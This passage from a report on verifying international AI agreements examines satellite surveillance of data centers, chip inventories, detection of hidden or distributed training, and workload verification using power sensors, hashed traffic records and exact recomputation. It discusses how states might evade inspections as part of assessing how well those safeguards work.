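| Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Possibly ByteDance | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Amazon's site uses more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, so ranking sites by power alone would be misleading. Any ranking also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven.

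Epoch AI tracks 99 sites, most of them in the United States. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that they held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The share was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. That is fast progress for a small group working from public sources, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Much less is public about China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count, which includes ordinary data centers, is over 24 gigawatts.

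### From megawatts to days

A government worried about a training run wants to know how soon a site could finish one. Suppose that satellite images show cooling for 100 MW of IT power. Assume that each chip, with its share of the other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts and, as in the earlier example, manages 40 percent of 10^15 operations a second. Then the site holds

100 MW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 chips,

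and a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

Those figures apply to chips like the H100. The filing on Colossus 2 lists 220 MW for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors, or 2 kilowatts each, and about 2.3 kilowatts with the network and other equipment. Each does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 100 MW powers fewer chips, but they finish training sooner. Training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, also halves the time. Epoch AI believes most leading developers do this. The last row of the table uses Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity.

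| Chips at a 100 MW site | Number of chips | Days for 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older chips, 1.4 kW each | 71,000 | 40 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 44,000 | 26 |
| Nvidia GB300, 8-bit numbers | 44,000 | 13 |
| Huawei's mix at Horinger | 66,000 | 61 |

If the power estimate is off by a factor of up to 1.4, the 26-day estimate could become anything from 19 to 37 days. Not knowing which chips the developer has or how it uses them matters more, since the estimates in the table range from 13 to 61 days at the same power. An analyst would therefore learn more from a supplier's delivery records than from a sharper photograph.

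On the same assumptions as the 40-day estimate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about two days using all of Colossus 2 and about 36 days at Horinger. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image of Horinger was from 20 August, so the campus could have finished two such runs since then. A government could order images more often, but they would look much the same before, during and after a run. Photographs are good evidence of what a site could do over the coming months, but they give hardly any warning that a run has begun.

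### What the image leaves out

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis. Epoch AI's notes on a satellite image from 15 June describe no major change since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. A different company was using every chip there to train or run different models, but the change was not visible from space, and the image could have looked the same if the new tenant had been a defense ministry.

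Sometimes the user is unknown from the start. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* tracks each building at the larger of the two Chinese sites above, but marks both the chips' owner and their user, ByteDance, as speculative.

It is just as hard to see whether chips are training a model or serving one to users. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to people familiar with the plan. Satellite images may one day show that the site has enough cooling for that many chips, but they couldn't show what DeepSeek does with them, and DeepSeek could switch them to training without moving any equipment.

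Researchers disagree about whether satellites can distinguish AI data centers from ordinary ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely. Epoch AI did distinguish them at Horinger, where some buildings had far denser cooling than others that were otherwise almost identical. Dense cooling is good evidence against ordinary data storage, but the Texas bitcoin mine shows that it isn't proof of AI. The Federation of American Scientists cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. Epoch AI's results have since weakened the point about power use, but the point about chip type still holds.

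### What cooperative flights would add

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include aerial surveillance. There appears to be no published test of treaty-style flights over data centers, so the case for them depends on what the sensors could do and how governments would use the results.

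Flights would add little to the optical images that satellites already provide. In June 2026 Changguang Satellite, a Chinese company under American sanctions, released pictures of the headquarters of Nvidia and Apple and called them "routine satellite news", according to *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang, 2026). An aircraft can photograph a building from the side, which may help to identify equipment. It can also fly under cloud, but this matters less here because new cooling towers stay where they are and an analyst can usually wait a week for clear weather.

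Infrared is the exception, because a scan at the 1992 treaty's infrared limit would have 49 pixels for every one in SatVu's image of the same ground. A chiller narrower than one SatVu pixel would be several pixels wide in the scan, so an analyst might see which units were running. A low flight in Red Oak, Texas, gives some idea of the benefit. SynMax, which sells thermal drone surveys, found a data center building there already operating in January 2026, although an industry database listed it as under construction and due to start at the end of February.

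Such a scan would also help an attacker by showing which transformers and coolers carry the load. The host could reduce this risk by limiting the scan's resolution, which it cannot do with a rival's satellites. Even one day's notice of the route would let an operator mislead the visitors about how busy the site is, because chips can go idle or take on meaningless work within minutes. A host can't build or remove a hundred chillers in a day, but satellites already show the chillers.

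The argument that flights would produce evidence everyone can use is weaker than in 1992, because anyone can now buy a satellite image of the same site. A high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Photographing all 99 of Epoch AI's sites every month at $3,000 each would cost about $3.6 million a year, which a group of small states could share. They would still need trained analysts, and a satellite company's home government might stop it from selling images during a crisis. An agreement could address both problems without aircraft by paying for a common archive with suppliers in several countries.

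Allowing a rival's plane to fly over a national AI project would also be a striking political signal, but how much it reassured anyone would depend on what the host risked. A government that permits flights over a few declared sites, which already appear in public satellite images, risks little even if it is cheating elsewhere. Permission to fly anywhere in the country would be much more reassuring, but it would also expose other military secrets, and China never joined the Open Skies Treaty, which required members to grant it.

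The exchange would also be uneven. In the United States, private groups already make such flights. Critics of xAI, the company behind Colossus, commissioned a flight that found 35 gas turbines in Memphis when the company had permission for 15. xAI began to remove the surplus after public complaints. Nobody can charter a plane to inspect Horinger, so mutual flights would give Washington more new information than Beijing, and Beijing would probably want something in return.

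Satellites, combined with a few commitments from states, would provide most of the information that aircraft could, at lower cost. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, point to the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, in which Washington and Moscow agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and to exchange data about their forces. An AI agreement could similarly require states to leave cooling equipment and substations uncovered, and to declare the power and chip type of each large site. Images don't show the chip type, so the declaration would fill that gap, though someone would still have to check it.

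Infrared imaging is the one good technical reason left for flights, and it hardly justifies a fleet of treaty aircraft. SynMax charges $1,000 for a thermal drone visit. Both sides could examine a drone and fly it together over a declared site, on a fixed route and at an agreed resolution. This could provide the same kind of image without requiring the host to open the rest of its airspace.

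## Finding undeclared chips and hidden data centers

A state that wanted to train a military model in secret would avoid large new buildings that satellites can spot, and might spread its chips across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, therefore recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them and relying less on searching for secret buildings.

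### Keeping count of chips

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten note that production also depends on just three firms for the fast memory these chips need, and on ASML alone, in the Netherlands, for the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at the chip plants could record each chip's serial number and match it against sales, shipping and installation records. They would also need access to plants in China, where some of Huawei's AI chips are made.

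Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody has kept a central record of them. Scher and Thiergart propose that each state declare where its AI chips are. Inspectors would then check a random sample at each site, install cameras, and keep a registry of later sales and moves. The registry could start within a year if governments agreed to it. Random checks are efficient. If 2 percent of the chips on a site's list are missing, an inspector who looks for 150 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

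However, such checks only test chips on the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of precedents for AI agreements, warns that a state could also keep extra chips inside a declared data center. It might hide them among ordinary servers or in a secret room, or have staff move them during an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors compare the building with its design plans, as nuclear inspectors do.

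Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip would identify itself with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand tampering by a capable state, and expect secure new ones to take at least two years. Tamper-proof attachments for existing chips might be ready sooner, but somebody has to install them on each chip, so they can't reveal chips that inspectors haven't found.

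### A material balance

Nuclear inspectors regularly compare what a state says it has with what they find. For chips, the sum would be

expected stock = opening count + production + imports − exports − retirements.

Here is an invented year for a country with two million AI chips.

| Entry | Chips |
| --- | --- |
| Opening count | 2,000,000 |
| Made at home | + 200,000 |
| Imported | + 400,000 |
| Exported | − 50,000 |
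| Retired or destroyed | − 150,000 |
| Expected at the end of the year | 2,400,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 2,352,000 |
| Missing | 48,000 |

The gap is only 2 percent, but at the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, 48,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 60 days.

The gap may also have an innocent cause. A reseller might report one shipment twice, or a data center might throw out broken equipment without recording it. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, two million chips running all year would have about 350,000 failures. Most would need only a repair, but with so many failures, a state could easily pass off diverted chips as broken unless inspectors counted dead chips before they were destroyed. The parties would also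 have to decide how large a gap justifies an inquiry. If honest records are often wrong by 1 percent, a state could divert 20,000 chips a year without standing out.

Errors at least this large do happen. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a category called "Other", which had inflated its estimate of the world's stock by the equivalent of about a million H100s, or around 5 percent. That is about twenty times the gap in the example. Epoch AI works from public information, and governments with access to company records should do better.

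A balance can also come out perfectly while chips are missing. If a state hides 100,000 chips before the first count, they never enter the books. This is a weakness of the plan by AI Futures Project, which aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI compute. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust each other's opening declarations. Even if the plan met its target, the remaining 1 percent could complete the same run in about two weeks, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide.

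They also report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably identify most of the other owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore contain at most about a million chips, and probably fewer, since they are unlikely to all be in one place.

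To give a complete first count of its chips, China would have to include those that its companies obtained in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, while indictments and press reports account for fewer than 300,000. Beijing would probably want a promise that Washington wouldn't use the inventory to prosecute the suppliers.

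### Ten ways to look

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods for detecting forbidden data centers and training runs. They wanted warnings to be early and reliable, and expected the methods to make up for each other's weaknesses. Five need little or no help from the suspected state, three need access, and two need special hardware.

| Method | What it might reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
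| Remote sensing | Large buildings with heavy cooling | Small or underground sites |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows | Small or closely guarded teams |
| Energy monitoring | Large, constant loads | Sites that share a big user's supply |
| Customs data | Surges in chip imports | Chips made at home, older chips |
| Financial intelligence | Big purchases of hardware | Purchases through front companies |
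| Data center inspections | The contents of a known site | Sites nobody suspects |
| Chip plant inspections | How many chips a plant makes | Chips made before inspections began |
| AI developer inspections | Projects that staff and records describe | Teams the inspectors never meet |
| Location tracking on chips | Where new chips are | Older chips without the feature |
| Automatic reports from chips | Forbidden use of a chip | Older or altered chips |

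The list was a first survey and included little about how small a site each method could find. Koopmanschap and Barten have since estimated that satellites become unreliable at detecting sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts (MW). A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and needs no unusual cooling. Scher and Thiergart shifted the emphasis from finding buildings to finding chips, and Rahman has worked out what training across many small sites would cost.

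Customs data can help detect chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Epoch AI published the comparison in September 2026, long after many of them would have arrived.

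Procurement records have a better chance of leading to a particular building, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified programs will probably have bought chips through traceable channels. That is likely for chips already bought, but a government that expects inspections can plan later purchases more carefully. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, makes a sensible but undeveloped proposal to combine data on purchases, permits, hiring and water use, much as banks look for money laundering.

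*Staff movements* can expose a project whose buildings nobody has seen. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker today, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret. Engineers can also run a hidden cluster from their usual offices.

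*Whistleblowers* need a motive and a safe way to report. Wasil and colleagues cite an American program for reporting financial crimes, which paid three people $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Rahman rates such programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, which can isolate their staff and punish them severely. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, though a state could keep the people who know most away from the interviewers.

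Spies and hackers may learn about a site that appears in no records. But a government may withhold its evidence to protect a source, and its rival can then dismiss the accusation. A challenge inspection could settle the matter if the intelligence gives a location and inspectors arrive before the host can clear it.

### What the power grid can show

Electric utilities already find hidden equipment by a method much like the material balance for chips. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two didn't match. This helped it cut the theft by more than 80 percent. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a typical growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

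A cluster of 16 H100s, including cooling, uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall argues that such a cluster would stand out on its own meter because it runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing time. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding clusters by their power use, since millions of ordinary businesses draw similar amounts. Steady use would help distinguish a cluster from those businesses, but detecting it requires detailed data from the utility.

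A cluster is harder to find if it shares the meter of a much larger user. Parshall counts roughly 235,000 sites in the United States that could conceal 16 chips this way. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such clusters for two years. Inspectors visiting these sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one cluster. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 clusters, so the same chance would take about 24,000 visits a year, not far short of the 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency makes.

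These figures assume that every visit to the right place succeeds and that the grid data are accurate. Both assumptions may be reasonable when a government polices private companies at home, but a state hiding its own project could falsify the data or generate its own power. China and the United States also seem unlikely to accept thousands of surprise visits. Under their last nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia allowed each other at most 18 inspections a year.

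A hidden data center that got its power from outside the grid would still have to be built and maintained. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers secret sites with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. One could in principle be built under the sea, but the ships needed to build it would attract attention, and technicians would struggle to reach broken hardware. An underground site is easier to maintain than an undersea one, and an ordinary industrial building is the easiest of the three.

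### Training spread over many small sites

Developers usually train a model in one data center because the chips constantly exchange updates. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it separately for a number of steps, and then combines its changes with those from the other sites. Rahman finds that an internet connection of 100 megabits per second could be enough to link the sites, though it is thousands of times slower than the links inside a modern data center.

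Satellites are of little use for finding a training run split across many small sites. The cost of such a run depends on how small the sites are. Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what someone would need for a run of up to two years if every site had to stay below the compute of 16 H100s.

| Size of the run, in operations | Sites | Cost of hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million |
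| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The computation required rises steeply because the copies drift apart between updates and because each small site has too little memory for a large model. In the last row, the chips perform about twelve times as many operations as a well-designed run in a single data center would need to produce an equally good model. Slow connections increase it further. For the run of 10^25 operations, cutting the connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the number of sites from 34 to 3,082.

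The larger figures are very uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind used only about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Parshall modified Rahman's simulator, assumed connections ten times faster, and estimated about 130 sites for a run of 10^26 operations, compared with Rahman's 4,706. If Parshall's estimate is more accurate, inspectors would have far fewer sites to find.

MIRI's draft treaty would make states register any cluster with more compute than 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay under that limit and still train a large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a limit on memory as well, and estimates that this would nearly double the cost of evasion and force evaders to use five times as many sites. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret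 when most chips are already supervised, whistleblowers are rewarded and there are surprise inspections.

That conclusion is fairly convincing for a private company, which would need technicians at hundreds of sites and couldn't stop all of them from talking. It is less convincing for a government, and Rahman rates none of these measures better than "medium" against a state. A state hiding its own program also doesn't need to keep its sites under a registration limit. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of 20 sites with 5,000 chips apiece. Each site would draw about 6 MW, less than satellites can reliably detect. Together the sites could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 38 days, even if splitting the work made it take 30 percent longer.

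### Warning before the model is finished

Because a finished model is so easy to copy, inspectors have to find a secret project before training ends. If they draw up accounts once a year, they may not learn about the 48,000 missing chips from the earlier example until ten months after a 60-day training run could have started. Monthly accounts would be better but could still be too slow. If inspectors discover the gap on day 30, analysts spend two weeks ruling out a clerical error, and the governments argue for three weeks about an inspection, the inspectors will arrive on day 65, when the run could already have finished.

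How long a secret run is likely to last depends on how fast AI is progressing. If a run takes too long, a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting,

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

in which the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates T is about four and a half months, while under a treaty that greatly slowed AI it would be about two years. Parshall's inspection figures assume the slower world. An open skies regime without limits on development would have to give warning within months.

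Random inspections can be as likely to detect a short training run as a long one, because finishing in a quarter of the time takes about four times as many chips and therefore more sites. But inspectors may not find a site until late in the run. If they have a 95 percent chance of finding one by the end, they have only a 78 percent chance by the halfway point. Finding one site also may not stop the run, since newer training methods allow it to continue after losing some of its sites.

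The best time to catch a secret project is before training starts, while the state is still buying chips, installing power and cooling, and recruiting staff. Chip accounts and procurement records are more useful for this than methods that look for a running cluster, as long as someone examines the records promptly.

### How much a state could hide

Optimists and pessimists often assume different opponents. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* predicts that inspectors working alongside laboratory staff would make an unapproved run extremely hard to conceal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years, even on pessimistic assumptions.

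| Source | Estimate | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Frontiers | A secret run would be extremely hard to conceal | Inspectors have wide access to staff and equipment |
| MIRI | A secret distributed run is highly unlikely to stay hidden | States already supervise most chips |
| Parshall | Inspectors can usually find a run of 10^26 operations | Data from the grid are honest |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s remain possible | The owner actively hides them |
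| Scher and Thiergart | A state can probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips | The state already has the chips |

The pessimistic estimates are the better guide for military AI, because the party hiding the chips would be a government with its own guarded bases and power plants. Better checks inside known data centers won't reveal chips hidden elsewhere. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for such checks, acknowledges that they depend on trusted chip tracking, which it leaves aside as a mainly political task.

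Still, a state can probably hide only a limited number of chips. A major power could fairly easily conceal several thousand, and might hide tens of thousands for months, but a million would leave evidence in factory records, in electricity use and among thousands of workers. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100s would have about 3 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, so it would need 58 days for a run that Colossus 2 could complete in two. An inspection regime with good chip records could therefore offer some assurance that a rival isn't secretly building the world's largest AI project, but much less that it isn't training a smaller model for a particular military task.

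## Checking what a declared data center is computing

If a state declares a data center with 50,000 chips and lets its rival's inspectors in, they can count the chips and measure the building's power use, but neither figure shows what the chips are calculating. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its calculations without special tools.

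Handing over the host's code, data and weights would give a rival what it would most like to steal, so workload verification tries to establish a few agreed facts about a computation while keeping the rest hidden. Researchers call the inspecting side the *verifier* and the host the *prover*, because the host has to show that its chips did what it declared.

The verifier doesn't need to understand every calculation. Under the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the prover keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks it. The two sides then work out whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a violation. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours. If the checks confirm 95 percent of them, the remaining 5.4 million are enough for about 8 × 10^24 operations at the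 speed assumed in the earlier examples. That is too few for a secret training run of 10^26 operations, but it might be enough to train a smaller military model.

### Six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sorts the available methods into six layers. Each layer, once fully developed, could show compliance on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

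| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what a chip ran | Rivals may distrust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical traces, compared with declared work | The analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
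| Whistleblower programs | Reports from insiders | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and hackers find | Other states can't easily confirm it |

States would need little preparation to start using the three layers that rely on people. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

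The layers have to check both whether the declared jobs were as described and whether the chips did anything else. A data center could run every declared job as described and still use idle time at night for an unregistered project.

### Chips that vouch for their own work

Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip takes a digital fingerprint of the code and the model. It then uses the key to sign a statement that they are running in a protected part of its memory, which even the machine's owner can't read. The verifier receives the signed statement but not the code or the model. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell chips have this feature. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers such checks possible today, on a limited scale, for computations that aren't very sensitive.

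The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip and holds the keys. China has little reason to trust an American chip's signature about an American data center, and the United States would feel the same about a Huawei chip in a Chinese one. Neither side can settle the matter by examining the chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford initiative's longer report, says that it is not feasible to check the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip, and that any technique that might do so would destroy the chip.

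In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a workshop in the United States. The organizers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says that confidential computing gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and a state can attack chips in its own buildings for as long as it likes. Current versions of the technology also generally don't suit the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

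Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor to each existing chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, and an enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They also favor limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, which is much simpler. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. A link of 10 megabytes a second can carry many written answers, but it would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Methods like DiLoCo, which need fewer updates, make this limit less effective, but the verifier can enforce it without seeing any code.

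### What a power cable reveals

Training and inference use electricity in different patterns. In each training step, a chip runs the model, calculates how to improve it and then updates the weights. Memory speed mostly determines how fast the update runs, so the chip's calculating units have less to do and its power use briefly dips. Inference does not update the weights, so it does not produce this dip.

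Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect AI training from readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. They reached 98 percent accuracy across nine types of GPU, but detected training only 43 percent of the time under the hardest disguise they tested. A worse problem is that the operator's software supplies the readings, so a state could replay old ones to hide training.

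A sensor owned by the verifier avoids this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. Using 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in the detector's training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector trained on examples of the other disguises caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth changed only a small set of added weights and mixed those changes into ordinary inference. The detector caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

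That detector still needs examples of cheating to train on. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the permitted activities, inference (a model serving users) and an idle chip, and set an alarm for anything different. During a day of testing, the alarm detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, typically three seconds after they began. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

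These results come from one chip running one very small model, and the chip was serving the model for only 28 minutes of those 8.8 hours. If 50,000 chips each had a sensor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would face about 5,700 false alarms an hour. The method also fails if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm's threshold, and the monitor then missed the best-hidden training entirely without raising any more false alarms. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have exposed the fault, because it still caught training that wasn't hidden.

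Measuring how much computing took place is harder than noticing that something unusual has started. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) attributes the difficulty to variation in the energy needed for one operation, which depends on the numbers involved, their precision and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, so a state can run its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saves for hidden work. In the worst case, a power meter on A100 chips couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of everything the chips could do at their declared precision. The figure can exceed 100 percent because less precise calculations run faster. One concrete method of matching the expected energy use would hide at least 41 percent.

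Under the strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example behaved like A100s, that limit would still allow about 2.3 × 10^25 hidden operations in 90 days, more than twice the European Union's reporting threshold.

### From sealed record to agreed answer

Power readings don't show which model a data center ran or what it was for. To learn that, a verifier needs records of the work that the prover can't alter afterward and that the verifier can't read.

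Both properties come from a *cryptographic commitment*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, perhaps 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to find another file that gives the same string. If the prover hands over the string today and the file next month, the verifier can hash the file and confirm that it hasn't changed. If the file is short or predictable, the prover needs to add a long random number before hashing it, so that the verifier can't discover its contents by hashing guesses.

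Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use commitments in a design for rivals who don't trust each other's electronics. They work out the details of a gateway that records a data center's traffic, and leave the facility that later examines the records to other researchers. Together the two would work like this:

1. Inspectors confirm that every data cable into or out of the chip halls passes through the gateway. Guards or cameras then watch for new connections.
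2. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the original records.
3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. By then the prover can no longer change the records behind them.
4. The prover brings those records, with the model and software they refer to, into a secured facility, which hashes them again to confirm that they are the right ones.
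5. The facility repeats the computation and compares the result with what left the data center. It also checks whether the job was allowed, for example by looking for the model on an agreed list.
6. The verifier receives an answer in a form fixed in advance, such as "matches, permitted", and nothing else.

Each side has to trust only its own processors in the gateway. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fiber that carries the hashes out to the verifier, giving the prover an identical copy. The prover can check this copy against hashes it calculates itself, to confirm that no secrets went out with them. A splitter is a simple optical part without software, so both sides can inspect it.

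The prover might still try to smuggle results out inside ordinary traffic. Every internet packet has some arbitrary numbers in its header, and the prover could choose them to encode a message. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, since the gaps between them could encode a message too.

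Nobody has yet tested the whole gateway in hardware. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

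### How many jobs to check

The secured facility can be small because it only has to repeat a sample of the work. If the verifier checks each job with probability s, and k of the jobs are illicit, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

With 1 percent of jobs checked and 300 illicit ones, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

| Illicit jobs | 0.1% of jobs checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
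| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a prover that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records the data center has.

The formula holds only if the verifier selects every job independently, the prover can't predict which jobs will be selected, and a check always recognizes an illicit job. If half of the illicit jobs pass as legitimate when checked, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. An operator could also try to pack the work of 300 illicit jobs into one job, which a 1 percent sample would miss 99 times out of 100. The parties therefore need to limit how much computing a single record can cover.

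The assumption of complete coverage is the hardest to satisfy. A job that appears in no record can't be in the sample, however many records the verifier checks. The gateway monitors only what crosses the boundary of the data center, so it would miss a secret run that used data already inside and sent nothing out. Power sensors could help by showing that chips were busy when the records list them as idle.

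### Repeating a calculation exactly

Two computers can run the same AI calculation correctly and still give slightly different answers, because they round as they add and may add the numbers in a different order. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or with how many requests the chip handles together.

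If the checker tolerates such differences, a cheat can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word fragment) could get past a good tolerant check. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

The solution may be to record the conditions and repeat the rounding too. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format and number of requests processed together were the same. Only the number of requests changes while a service is running, so the prover would need to log one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of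 Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, so a verifier might not need the prover's type of chip. But Cankaya tested the program on a small model, and some software for compressed models still adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

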